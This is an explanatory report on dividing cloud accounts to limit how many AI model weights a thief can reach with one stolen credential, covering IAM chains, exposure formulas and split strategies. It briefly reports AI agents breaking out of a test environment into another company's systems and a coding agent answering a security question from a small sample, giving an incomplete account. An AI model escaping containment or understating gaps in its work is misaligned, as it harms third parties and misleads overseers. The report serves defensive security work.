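# How finely to split cloud accounts to protect AI model weights

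## Cloud accounts, credentials and where model weights sit

Many companies that develop large AI models train them on computers rented from a public cloud provider, usually Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what it can do. The company stores the weights as files with the provider, and anyone who copies those files has the model. All three providers let customers divide what they rent into separate accounts, and AWS recommends using many, partly to keep an intruder in one account from reaching the others.

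Splitting a lab's cloud resources across many accounts can greatly limit what a thief can reach with one researcher's stolen login, but only if that login opens few of the accounts. An account boundary blocks access that nobody has granted, and researchers' logins tend to have a lot of access already granted.

### What an account is

A cloud account holds resources such as machines, storage and networks. It is not a person's username, and AWS warns against confusing the two in its definition of an account. The equivalent is called a project in Google Cloud and a subscription in Azure. Each account, project or subscription has its own quotas, which are the provider's limits on how much the customer can run there. All of a customer's accounts form an organization, which the customer can manage centrally.

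| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic container | Account | Project | Subscription |
| Group of containers | Organizational unit | Folder | Management group |
| Top level | Organization, run from a management account | Organization | Microsoft Entra tenant, with its root management group |
| Who can reach everything | Administrators of the management account | Organization administrators | Global Administrators |

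A Google Cloud project resembles an Azure subscription in billing and quotas, but Microsoft considers the project closer in function to a resource group, a smaller unit inside a subscription. Splitting into a hundred projects is therefore probably less drastic than splitting into a hundred subscriptions.

Every request to the cloud comes from an identity, which the caller proves with a credential such as a login session, access key or token. Policies list what each identity may do. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on, usually for a limited time.

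AWS denies every request by default, except those from the account's root user, the original login with full access (AWS, 2025). Any other request passes only if a policy allows it and no policy forbids it. When an identity in one account requests a resource in another, AWS runs this check in both accounts (AWS, *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*). The caller's account must allow the request, and the account that owns the resource must let the caller in.

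The second check matters most when permissions are too broad. Suppose a researcher's policy uses an asterisk to allow reading from every storage bucket. Within the researcher's own account, that policy is generally enough to read any bucket whose own policy doesn't deny access. In any other account, it gives no access until someone there names the researcher, or the researcher's whole account, in the bucket's policy. On AWS, exposing a bucket to another account therefore takes two mistakes instead of one.

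Google Cloud and Azure work differently, because people's identities there belong to the organization as a whole. A researcher still needs a role on a project to do anything in it, but the project can inherit that role from a higher level. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* defines the effective policy on a resource as the union of its own policy and the policies it inherits. A narrow allow policy on a project therefore does not restrict a broad role granted on the folder that contains it. Google Cloud also advises customers to grant a role on the folder when a user needs it in several projects. This is convenient, but if the folder holds projects that a lab separated to contain a thief, the grant undoes the separation for that user. It also covers any project added to the folder later.

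### What crosses the boundary

On AWS, people and software usually get access to another account by assuming a role there. An administrator attaches a trust policy to the role that names who in another account may assume it, and the caller receives temporary credentials with the role's permissions. Labs create some of these roles deliberately, but AWS creates others by default. When a customer creates an account through AWS Organizations, the service that groups accounts, AWS adds a role named OrganizationAccountAccessRole. This role has full administrative permissions and is open to identities in the management account, though they still need permission to assume it. A lab that creates a hundred accounts this way has a hundred administrator roles open to the same account, unless it later restricts them.

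Single sign-on lets a person log in once and then work in many accounts. AWS's version gives each user a web portal that lists the accounts the lab has assigned to them and the roles they can use. Customers can set sessions to last up to 90 days. If a thief takes over the session of a researcher assigned to 40 accounts, the thief can enter all 40. The double check doesn't prevent this, because the thief enters each account under a role that already exists there.

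Some administrator roles let their holders reach every account. On Azure, nobody has access to the root management group by default, but Microsoft's *What are Azure management groups?* notes that Global Administrators can give themselves access and then assign any role to anyone. Adding subscriptions to the same tenant therefore doesn't protect against a stolen Global Administrator login, and Microsoft recommends separate tenants for environments that must not share administrators. Google's organization administrators can view and manage every project, according to Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy*.

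Organization-wide policies also span accounts, but they work in the lab's favor. AWS calls them service control policies. Microsoft, in a comparison of its cloud with AWS, describes them as a ceiling on permissions that never grants anything and does not bind the management account. A lab could use one to forbid every other account from sharing storage with outsiders, and a thief who became administrator of one of those accounts could not lift the ban. AWS limits the length of these policies, which becomes awkward as rules and exceptions accumulate. Because the management account is exempt, a lab has good reason to keep research work out of it.

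The remaining route between accounts is the network. AWS recommends putting shared services and networking in their own accounts, which the accounts where people work connect to. These connections don't grant permission to read storage, but they let an intruder send traffic to machines and services in other accounts, and a flaw in one of those may be enough to let them in.

### One training run, from login to serving

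The example lab is an invented lab with 120 researchers in 6 teams. It has 4 models, and the frontier model accounts for 80% of the total value of their weights. The lab works in three environments (research, evaluation and serving) and carries out 30 large training runs and 2,000 smaller jobs a month. Everything depends on one set of shared services: a package mirror, an image registry, a job scheduler, a build system and a secrets store.

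The table follows the frontier model through one large run. Two of the identities in it belong to software. The job identity is the role a training or evaluation job runs under, and the node role belongs to the machine that runs the job.

| Stage | Where the weights sit | Identities involved | Shared services involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Nowhere yet, or in storage if the run starts from an older model | Researcher's sign-on session, researcher's cluster role | Sign-on directory, job scheduler |
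| Start-up | Moving from storage to the machines | Job identity, node role | Image registry, package mirror, secrets store, key management |
| Training | Accelerator memory, in pieces across many machines | Job identity, node role, cluster administrators | Job scheduler, logging |
| Checkpoints | Storage, in many copies | Job identity, researchers with read access, storage administrators | Key management, copying between regions |
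| Evaluation | Storage and a second set of machines | Evaluation job identity, evaluation staff | Job scheduler, image registry, secrets store |
| Serving | Memory on every serving machine | Serving identity, on-call engineers | Build system, image registry, key management |

Spreading these stages over several accounts does not by itself separate the identities. HKU SPACE's *Multi-account support for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod task governance*, a repost of a walkthrough by AWS staff, describes a setup with one account for the cluster of accelerators (the specialized chips that do the training), one for the data scientists and one for the training data. To submit a job, a scientist assumes a role in the cluster account that can start work only in the team's partition of the cluster. The job then runs under a job identity that can read from the data account.

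The scientist's own role needs no access to the data, but a scientist who can start jobs in the partition can start one that uses the job identity to read the data. A thief with the scientist's login can do the same, so a single credential gives access to all three accounts, including any weights stored in the third. The setup does limit access between teams, provided that each team has its own job identity, as the walkthrough recommends.

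People can also get access through the machines. On AWS's managed training clusters, each group of machines assumes a role that can reach storage, logs and a remote management service. AWS's sample policy for scientists lets them open a session on any machine that the remote management service covers, and from there they can usually act under that machine's role. A lab that uses AWS's samples unchanged therefore gives every scientist roughly the same access as the cluster itself. The samples are starting points, and a lab can attach a narrower role to each group of machines.

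Checkpoints, the saved states of a training run, add many more copies of the weights. Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025) reports that OpenAI writes one to Azure storage every several minutes, so that a run can restart after a failure or go back to an earlier point. A 90-day run that saves one every ten minutes writes about 13,000. The lab will delete most of them, but any left from the last weeks of the run is probably worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

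Keeping all of this in one place is more convenient. OpenAI would once have had to divide 1,000 petabytes among ten Azure storage accounts. (An Azure storage account is a container for files inside a subscription, so it is smaller than an account in the sense used here.) It can now keep that much in one storage account, and its storage manager sees not having to split the data as a benefit. Access rules can still separate data within a large store, but the boundaries between separate stores are gone.

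OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company controlled access to its weights. Researchers signed in through Microsoft's Entra directory, and an internal service called AccessManager handled requests for access. Storage that held weights required approval from several people, and the grants expired. OpenAI also restricted its build pipelines, because they can use secrets that would be valuable to an intruder. It has since tightened this setup. After a 2026 security incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI reported removing potentially vulnerable shared services and reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that are always on (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It did not say which services it removed.

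### Why a theft differs from an outage

Much of the general case for many accounts concerns temporary failures. AWS groups application problems, misconfigurations and malicious activity as events that an account boundary can contain. If a lab spreads its work evenly over a hundred accounts and an outage takes one down, about 1% of the work stops until somebody repairs it.

The theft of model weights can't be undone. RAND (2024), in a study of how to secure them, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. According to RAND, a stolen copy is valuable because running a model costs far less than training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Besides computing power, a thief needs only the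 model's architecture, which RAND thinks might be inferable from the weights.

A thief needs to read the weights only once, so theft becomes easier with each spare copy a lab keeps in case of an outage and each additional person who can read one. Suppose each of the example lab's 120 researchers can read the frontier model and has a 1% chance per year of having a credential stolen. The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one credential is stolen in a year is then 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. If only a team of 20 can read the model, the chance is about 18%. Splitting accounts lowers this chance only if it reduces the number of people whose credentials give access to the weights, directly or through intermediate steps. A list of those people is also the starting point for measuring blast radius, meaning all the weights an intruder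 can read from one stolen credential or compromised service.

Copying the weights takes little time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte, which takes a little over 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. At two bytes per parameter the transfer takes about 27 minutes, and at 1 gigabit per second the one-byte version takes 2 hours and 13 minutes. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring of AI models detects concerning activity. That system is meant to detect misbehaving models, so it is only a rough guide to how fast a lab would notice a human thief, but a thief with a fast link could finish before such an alert went out.

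RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, since terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a small file. This is true where the lab controls outbound traffic. OpenAI said in 2024 that its research environment blocks all outbound traffic except to approved destinations, so a terabyte leaving for an unknown address would stand out there. Size helps less inside the cloud. Microsoft puts the throughput of OpenAI's storage at 10 terabits per second, enough to move 1 terabyte in 0.8 seconds, so a theft would hardly show in the total. Azure can also copy files from one customer's storage to another's without routing them through the customer's own machines. A filter on the lab's internet connection would miss such a copy, so the lab would have to block it with rules on the storage itself.

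The provider's software enforces all of these boundaries on the provider's hardware, so they offer no protection against provider staff with deep enough access to the underlying systems, no matter how many accounts there are.

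## Measuring the blast radius of a stolen credential

The blast radius of a stolen credential is the set of model weights that a thief can read by using the credential and every permission it leads to. To find it, a lab lists every role the credential can assume, every job identity under which it can start a job, and the role of every machine on which it can open a session. Each of these identities may lead to others, so the lab repeats the search for each one until it finds nothing new. The blast radius is all the weights that the credential or any identity on the list can both fetch and decrypt. Exposure is the value of those weights as a fraction of the value of all the lab's weights.

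Checking only the stolen identity, without repeating the check for every identity it can reach, can make exposure look far too small. In the three-account AWS setup described earlier, a check of the scientist's own role alone would find no exposure in the data account, although the scientist can start a job that reads everything in it. *SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025) writes the rule as a union. If a thief can move from identity p₀ to p₁ and on to p₂, the thief can do everything that p₀, p₁ or p₂ can do.

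Engineers have long used "blast radius" to mean how much stops working when something fails, which can differ widely from how much a thief can steal. *C8s* (2026) describes a secure version of Kubernetes, the software that assigns work to the machines in a cluster. An intruder who takes over its control plane, the part that does the assigning, can stop every workload on the cluster but can't read any model, because the decryption keys go only to workloads that pass a hardware-backed check of what they are running. The blast radius is the whole cluster in the older sense and zero for weight theft. A stolen credential that can only read the checkpoint store lets the thief take every model in the store without breaking anything.

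Compartments are a better unit than accounts for measuring blast radius, since one researcher's session may open 40 accounts. A compartment is a set of weights and resources that one credential can open without opening any other set. If every scientist's login can reach the same three accounts, directly or indirectly, those accounts form one compartment. A single account can also hold several compartments if its permissions keep them apart.

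### Exposure with equal compartments

Suppose a lab divides its weights into k compartments of equal value, and each researcher can open d of them. A stolen researcher login then exposes d/k of the value directly. Suppose also that with probability q the thief goes on to take over a shared service, such as the job scheduler or the image registry, and that this service reaches a share s of the compartments. The average exposure is

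exposure = (1 − q) · d/k + q · max(s, d/k)

The left-hand term covers thieves who get no further than the login, and the right-hand term covers those who take over the shared service. The formula uses the maximum because a thief who takes over a service with little reach still has the researcher's access.

The table uses d = 2 and s = 1, so each researcher can open two compartments and the shared service reaches every compartment. These values and both values of q are assumptions. In practice, q and s depend on how a lab builds its shared services.

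| Compartments (k) | Share the login opens directly (d/k) | Exposure if q = 0.1 | Exposure if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.118 | 0.030 |

With q at 0.1, going from 4 compartments to 20 cuts exposure by about two-thirds, to 0.19. Going from 20 to 100 only brings it down to 0.118. A lab that stays at 20 compartments and cuts q to 0.01 gets exposure down to 0.109 without adding any accounts.

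When the shared service reaches everything, the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − q)(1 − d/k). This is symmetric in q and d/k, so halving the larger one reduces exposure more than halving the smaller. They are equal when k = d/q, which means 20 compartments if q is 0.1 and 200 if q is 0.01. With more compartments than that, the shared service contributes more to exposure than the researcher's own access does. Exposure never falls below q, however many compartments the lab creates.

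All of this depends on d staying at 2 while k grows, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the lab splits each of its 4 compartments into 5 and gives every researcher access to all the pieces of their original two compartments. Then k is 20 and d is 10, so exposure is still 0.55. The lab has five times as many accounts to run and no better protection against this kind of theft.

The formula also simplifies how the two kinds of access overlap. It takes the maximum, which assumes that the service can reach the researcher's compartments whenever it reaches more than the researcher does. If s is 0.2 and the researcher's 2 of 20 compartments are outside the service's reach, a thief who takes the service has 0.3 of the value, not 0.2. With q at 0.1, average exposure is then 0.12 instead of 0.11, a small error compared with the uncertainty in q.

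A bigger problem is that exposure is an average. With 100 compartments and q at 0.1, exposure is 0.118, but nine thefts in ten reach 2% of the value and the tenth reaches everything. Because nobody can undo a theft of weights, a lab should probably track the chance of losing everything separately from the average.

Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, calculate a similar quantity for networks of services. They multiply the probability that an intruder compromises each identity by the total importance of the services it leads to, then add up the results. Unlike exposure, this measure accounts for how often thefts happen. It also shows a limit of splitting. Suppose a system that issues credentials for everything a lab runs has a 1% chance of compromise per year. The expected annual loss is 1% of the total value. If ten separate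 issuers replace it, each covering a tenth of the lab and each with the same 1% chance, the expected loss is 10 × 1% × 0.1, which is still 1%. The lab is much less likely to lose everything at once, but its average loss falls only if the smaller issuers are also harder to break into.

Their model also has a counterpart to the shared service. In one example, two services on one side of a boundary accept credentials from an issuer on the other side. An intruder who compromises that issuer reaches both services, although the boundary is intact.

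Taipale and Lainio studied how much boundaries help by dividing a public benchmark application with 32 services into one to six domains, each with its own issuer. Every call that crosses a boundary adds delay, so they set a limit on the total. Choosing the boundaries by risk cut the expected loss by 31% to 36% compared with a single domain, depending on the limit, while choosing them to minimize delay cut it by only 12%. The probabilities and the importance of each service were synthetic, and the model leaves out software supply-chain attacks, such as a thief getting in through a compromised package mirror. Still, the results are some evidence that where a lab puts its boundaries matters as much as how many it has.

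### When one model holds most of the value

An AI lab's value is spread unevenly across its compartments, so treating them as equal is convenient but inaccurate. In the example lab, the frontier model holds 80% of the value, so the damage from a stolen login depends mostly on whether it can read that model.

If 40 of the 120 researchers can read the frontier model, a login stolen at random has a one in three chance of exposing at least 80% of the value. If 12 can, the chance is one in ten, and the frontier model's contribution to average exposure falls from 0.27 to 0.08. In general, a model's contribution is its share of the value multiplied by the share of researchers who can read it. The number of accounts is not part of this calculation. If the lab spread the frontier model's checkpoints over ten accounts and the same 40 people had access to all ten, the chance would still be one in three.

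The other three models contribute little in comparison. If all 120 researchers can read them, they add 0.2 to average exposure, and with 40 readers of the frontier model the total is 0.47. Cutting the readers of the smaller models from 120 to 30 would lower the total to 0.32, while cutting the readers of the frontier model from 40 to 12 would lower it to 0.28 and remove access for 28 people instead of 90.

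These figures count only what a login opens directly, not through a shared service. If a thief also has a 10% chance of taking over a shared service that reaches every model, the chance of losing the frontier model to a random stolen login is 40% with 40 readers and 19% with 12. With 12 readers, the shared service accounts for almost half of the risk.

A lab has to count a model's readers the same way it measures blast radius, by following chains of access. If 12 people have permission to read the frontier model and another 30 can start jobs under an identity that reads it, the model has 42 readers. The storage's permission list would show only the 12 people and the job identity.

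A thief who knows which researchers work on the frontier model will target one of them rather than steal a credential at random. A successful theft then exposes 80% of the value whether there are 12 readers or 40. A short list of readers still helps because the thief has fewer people to trick, and it costs less to give each reader protection such as a dedicated laptop.

How short the list should be is in dispute. RAND interviewed security experts for its study of model weights, and some of them held that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number of authorized people aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's benchmark for stopping criminal groups and insiders sets different caps for different kinds of access:

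| Kind of access to the weights | Cap |
|---|---|
| Running any code on them, with a limit on how much data comes out | 100 people |
| Direct access on an isolated network | 50 people |
| Making copies | 20 people |

The caps are absolute numbers, so they restrict small labs less than large ones. In the example lab, 100 people would be most of the research staff, and 20 would be one in six.

A limit on outgoing data slows a thief who can read a model's weights. RAND suggests a quota of about 1 gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, copying a 1-terabyte model would take 1,000 months with one stolen login and 20 months with 50. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might be nearly as useful, and advises labs to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller, which would cut the time with 50 logins to two months. Exposure as defined here doesn't account for quotas,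 so it would count each of those researchers as able to read the whole model. A lab with such a quota should therefore separately count the people who can read weights without one.

The case for fewer readers also applies to the research ideas behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these ideas and recommends compartments to reduce both the number of places where an idea is stored and the number of people who know all of it. Ideas spread through conversations and documents, but a lab can centralize weights on a few servers. Splitting accounts can work against that if each new account gets its own copy of the model.

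### Published measures of reach

A lab can find its real exposure only by computing it from its own permissions. Several researchers have published ways to score how far an identity or an intruder can reach, but none of these methods was designed for model weights.

*Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (Parisel, 2025) defines a Blast Radius Distance for Azure, which the open-source tool Silhouette computes. It scores each identity, up to a maximum of 1, by the largest distance between any two of its data permissions in the organization's Azure hierarchy. That hierarchy is a tree, with the tenant at depth 0, management groups below it and subscriptions at the ends. The distance between two permissions is 1/2^(2h+1), where h is the depth of the lowest point in the tree that contains both. The distance doubles if the identity can both read and write at the higher of the two locations.

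Parisel works through several cases:

| What the identity can do | Score |
|---|---|
| Write in one management group at depth 3 | 0.0078 |
| The same, plus full data access to a subscription inside that group | 0.0078 |
| Write in one management group and read in another, with a common parent at depth 1 | 0.125 |
| Read and write across the whole tenant | 1 |

The score covers permissions to read and write data, including those inherited through group membership. It counts access to one database the same as access to the whole subscription that contains it. *A Geometry-Grounded Data Perimeter in Azure* (2025) adds that each score applies to one identity, so there is no single score for a whole tenant.

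This is a reasonable way to find identities with access to parts of a company that should be separate, such as production and testing, but it is a bad guide to weight theft. A researcher who can read only one subscription at depth 4 scores 0.002, even if that subscription holds the frontier model and the real exposure is 0.8. Someone who can read two empty stores in branches that meet only at the tenant scores 0.5, though the real exposure is zero. A lab could also lower many of its scores by adding a layer of management groups, without changing anyone's access. The method also misses a researcher who can start a job under a more powerful identity, because it is based only on the data permissions an identity already has.

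*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) does take movement into account. It estimates the probability that an intruder who starts at one asset, such as a machine, eventually compromises each of the others. Its Blast-Radius Estimate is the average over all pairs of assets, counting the starting asset as already lost. A score of 30% means that an intruder who starts at a random asset would compromise 30% of the network on average. A hundred unconnected assets would score 1%. This estimate is closer to exposure, but it gives every asset the same weight. Equal weighting suits ransomware, where each locked machine adds to the damage, better than a theft in which one store holds most of the value.

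Both of these measures start from a single compromised point, but a thief may have several. Nguyen and colleagues' tool, SkyEye, uses a set of stolen AWS credentials together. One login may be able to list the roles in an account but not read their permissions, while another can do the reverse. SkyEye combines the information available to all the logins, follows chains of roles from each, and builds a fuller map of what each login can do.

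The researchers tested SkyEye on 22 AWS scenarios, six of which involved several users. Each tool's score was the share of the users' permissions, groups and available roles that it uncovered. SkyEye scored 1.00 in 20 scenarios, including all six with several users, and about 0.9 in the other two. The researchers ran five existing tools on one credential at a time, and none of these scored above 0.32 in the scenarios with several users. In one scenario, only one of the four users could gain the right to list every identity and policy in the account, by going through a chain of roles, and all five tools scored zero.

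The same people wrote SkyEye and its test scenarios, which all concern AWS, so its lead over the other tools is probably larger than it would be in an independent test. The scores also measure how much of the permission map an attacker can discover, not how much data the attacker can read, and a lab's own administrators can usually see the whole map anyway. They can still adopt SkyEye's practice of checking credentials in combination. Two researchers who can each open two different compartments out of 20 expose 0.2 of the value between them, compared with 0.1 for either alone. Combining credentials adds more exposure where a lab requires two people to approve access to its weights, because a thief needs both logins to get in.

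Labs may also want AI agents to do this work. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg et al., 2026) tested three systems on 28 security questions about a live multi-account AWS environment. Four concerned blast radius. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, had read-only credentials and AWS's command-line tool. The third system, the Sola Security Brain, ran on a cheaper Claude model but could query an inventory of resources and permissions that its makers had built in advance.

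A language model pooled all the findings and weighted them by importance, without information about which system had produced which answer. Each system's coverage is its share of that weighted pool.

| | Sola Security Brain | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 questions | 0.549 | 0.340 | 0.281 |
| The four blast-radius questions | 0.600 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| Ranking all resources by blast radius | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
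| Finding the identities with the widest reach | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Tracing how far an intruder gets from the most exposed resource | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The coding agents came fairly close when they had to trace outward from one resource. They did much worse when they had to check every resource or identity, as they would to find everyone who can read the frontier model.

In one case, Claude Code was asked which roles could read the storage buckets and reported that no bucket policies existed. It had sampled only 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets, which it disclosed in a note below the answer. In fact, 65 buckets had policies with a read grant open to anyone, although other settings may have blocked some of those grants. Even a random sample of 40 would have missed all 65 about 59% of the time. If a single bucket held a stray copy of the frontier model, such a sample would include it less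 than 1% of the time.

The paper comes from Sola Security, which makes the winning product. A finding that all three systems missed lowered no system's score, so 0.600 doesn't mean that the Sola system found 60% of what was there. The systems differed in both their underlying models and their access to an inventory, so the test can't separate the two effects, although the Sola system won with the cheaper model. The coding agents had limits on time or turns and averaged less than three minutes per question. A lab measuring its own blast radius could let them run for hours, but it would still need to confirm that they had listed every bucket and role, and each new account adds more of both.

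## Splitting accounts by environment, team, model or training run

Extra accounts lower exposure only if they reduce the share of a lab's weights that each researcher can open, so it matters how the lab divides its weights among accounts. It could create one account for each environment, team, model or training run. Each option needs a rule for assigning every set of weights to an account, and under all four, some weights are hard to assign.

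| Split | Where a set of weights goes | Accounts in the example lab | Weights that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The environment that uses it | 3 | Unreleased checkpoints |
| Team | The team that trained it | 6 | A base model that every team needs |
| Model | The model it is a version of | 4 | A model made from several others |
| Training run | The run that wrote it | 30 new ones a month | A checkpoint that the next run starts from |

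These numbers leave out the accounts for logs, networking and shared services, which the lab would need under any split.

### By environment

*Organizing Your AWS Environment Using Multiple Accounts* (AWS, 2025) recommends keeping production, the systems that customers use, separate from development and testing. The example lab would have separate accounts for research, evaluation and serving. Each account would hold the weights its environment uses, so the lab would copy a model's weights from the research account to the serving account when releasing the model.

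Developers need to change things quickly and try unfamiliar tools, while a system with customers needs careful changes and few people with access. One set of permissions can't suit both, so each environment gets its own account and rules. The default separation between AWS accounts then keeps production data out of test systems. Production gets the strictest rules, on the assumption that it holds the data most worth stealing.

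Google Cloud's guide to choosing a resource hierarchy describes an invented financial company whose controls differ by environment. In production, the company protects its encryption keys with tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules and gives access mostly to automated deployment processes. In development, employees and outside consultants can work under looser authentication requirements.

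That arrangement suits a payments company, whose customers' data is in production, but not an AI lab, whose most valuable weights may belong to an unreleased model. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that such weights are "paramount to protect". Until release they sit in the research environment, and a lab that copied Google's fictional company would keep them where the most people work under the loosest rules. Some valuable models never reach production. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, AI agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model responsible for most of the activity was an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

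Software companies can also keep real data out of their test systems, but a lab often can't keep its weights out of them. AWS recommends using test data in these systems wherever feasible, so that the people working on them don't need production data. A lab can debug its evaluation software on a small model with random weights, but it has to run the frontier model to measure what that model can do. All three environments therefore hold the frontier weights at some point, and the accounts separate copies of the same weights.

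Dividing the research environment, with frontier checkpoints in one part and work on small models in another, is probably better than reversing the usual order and putting the strictest rules on all research. The stricter rules would take away the freedom that the split was meant to give researchers. In 2024, OpenAI described "a series of research environments" for frontier models but didn't explain how they differed. Google Cloud recommends against organizing by environment where policies differ strongly between teams or applications, and a lab's policies for its frontier model and for a small experimental model should differ a lot.

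AWS also suggests sandbox accounts, one for each person or team, where people can experiment freely but have no access to internal data. The example lab could have 6 of these, one per team, or 120, one per person. They would hold no weights, so they wouldn't lower exposure by themselves, but researchers could try unfamiliar software there without putting the checkpoints at risk.

### By team

Yi (2024), in *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy*, argues for separate accounts using an imaginary company of about a hundred developers, close to the size of the example lab. If the company keeps everything in one account, every developer can see every product's servers, files and databases. An administrator can prevent this with permissions for specific resources, but has to work out which team uses each resource, write policies for each team and revise them whenever something changes.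 Giving each team its own account avoids most of this work, because developers can open only their own team's account. When someone changes teams, the administrator removes one login and creates another.

Splitting accounts by team works as long as people need only what their own team makes and each person belongs to one team. In the example lab, some people need what other teams make, and some belong to more than one team.

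All six of the lab's teams build on the same base model, a general model that is trained first and then adapted for different purposes. If weights belong to the team that trained them, the base model belongs to one team, but the other five need it too. The lab can copy it into all six accounts, but then a thief could steal it from any of them. Or it can keep one copy and let the other five accounts read it, but then researchers from every team can reach it, at least through the jobs they start.

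Yi recommends sharing one copy of large files such as AI model parameters and datasets, because duplicating them is expensive. Cost is a strong reason to share a dataset of several petabytes but a weak one to share a 1-terabyte model, since five extra copies take up very little space next to the 13,000 checkpoints that a 90-day run can write. A better reason to share is that the lab then has only one copy to monitor and restrict.

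Either way, the team boundary doesn't protect the base model. The loss is modest if that model is one of the lab's three smaller ones, but if it is the starting version of the frontier model, the split leaves most of the lab's value unprotected.

Suppose that 20 of the 120 researchers belong to two teams. The lab then has 140 team memberships to manage, and those 20 people can each open two accounts. Yi describes this as annoying without single sign-on, because a developer has to log in again with a second authentication factor at every switch, and a browser can't hold both sessions at once. Yi recommends AWS's single sign-on service, which nearly any lab would want. But the repeated logins also hindered thieves, because a stolen session opened only one of the two accounts.

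Teams also merge and split. If the example lab merged two of its teams, it would have to move one team's checkpoints into the other's account or keep an account for a team that no longer exists. This is one reason to be wary of copying a company's reporting structure into its cloud, which both AWS and Google Cloud advise against. AWS does suggest separate production accounts for systems with different owners, so a lab can still split those accounts by who is responsible for each system. Google Cloud's closest equivalent to a team split is a hierarchy built around accountable product teams. It reserves this for organizations whose products are independent and share few policies, which rules out six teams that adapt one base model.

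### By model

Giving each model its own account matches the distribution of the lab's value most closely. The example lab would have four accounts, one holding 80% of the value. Each account would contain one model's checkpoints and the copies used for evaluation and serving.

AWS's advice about sensitive data supports this split more directly than its advice about environments supports the environment split. AWS recommends dedicated accounts for sensitive data stores because customers can then control who enters the account instead of managing detailed permissions inside a broad one, and because fewer people and programs touch the data. For weights, the argument depends on most of the value being in a few models, as in the example lab, and on most researchers being able to work without the most valuable model. The second condition is plausible where many researchers study small models, but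 much less so where the whole staff is working on the next frontier model, since the lab would then give nearly everyone access to the frontier account and gain very little from the split.

The lab also has to know which model a given file belongs to, and this gets difficult when it makes new models from old ones. The common methods for making new models this way need different kinds of access.

| How the lab makes the new model | What the job needs from the older model | Where the result could go |
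|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training on new data) | Its weights | The older model's account |
| Fine-tuning that saves only a small file of changes, called an adapter | Its weights | Any account, since the adapter is of little use without the older model |
| Distillation (training a model to imitate another) | Its outputs | An account of its own |
| Merging (combining the weights of several models) | The weights of every model in the merge | The account of the most valuable one |

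Distillation is the easiest to keep separate, because the new model's training job can query the older model and collect its answers without permission to read its weights. The new model may still have much of the older one's ability, so the lab should protect it based on its own value. A merge is the hardest, because one job identity has to read from two or more accounts. Anyone who can start jobs under that identity can read the weights in all of those accounts until the lab withdraws the permission.

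A lab can have many more models than products. OpenAI's technical report mentions experimental checkpoints used only for internal research, training or evaluation, and undeployed models used as teachers for distillation. If each of the example lab's four models had ten fine-tuned versions, and each version counted as a separate model, the lab would need 44 accounts instead of 4.

The lab could avoid this by placing each new model with the most valuable of the models it came from. Government agencies treat classified documents similarly. A new document normally takes the highest classification of its sources, and AWS advises government customers to keep data of only one classification in each account. The rule is easy to apply, but it can give many people access to the frontier account. If the lab fine-tunes the frontier model separately for each of its six teams of 20, all six versions go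 into the frontier account, so all 120 people need access to that account and can read the frontier model.

Giving each version of a model its own account doesn't help much. Each team can then open only one of the six accounts, but that account holds a model worth about as much as the original, so 120 people can still read frontier weights.

The number falls only if some teams never receive the weights. The lab could run a service in the frontier account that fine-tunes the model on a team's data and lets the team query the result, much as AI companies do for outside customers. A team that studies the model's internals would still need the weights, or at least a service that reports on those internals. A thief who took over the service might get the frontier model, so the lab would trade some risk from stolen researcher logins for risk from a shared service.

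### By training run

The example lab starts 30 large runs a month, so it would open 360 accounts a year if each run had its own. If each run takes 90 days and the lab closes its account on the last day, about 90 accounts are open at any time. If the lab keeps each account for another year in case someone needs the checkpoints, about 450 are open. Giving each of the 2,000 smaller monthly jobs an account as well would add 24,000 a year, far more than the providers' limits on creating and closing accounts probably allow.

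The argument for giving each training run its own account is that a run has very specific needs. It reads a starting checkpoint, a dataset and some code, and it writes new checkpoints, so the lab can give its job identity permission for exactly those things. Researchers who work on one run don't usually need to write to another. When the run ends, the lab can remove everyone's access to the account, whereas the other splits leave access open for as long as the environment, team or model exists.

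Checkpoints are still needed after a run ends, though. Evaluation jobs test the finished model, serving machines load it, and often another run continues from it. Suppose the frontier model goes through five runs in a row, each starting from the last checkpoint of the one before. The lab could leave every checkpoint in the account of the run that produced it and let each run read from the previous run's account. If the permission covers only that last checkpoint, the fifth run's job identity can read its own account and one checkpoint in the fourth run's account.

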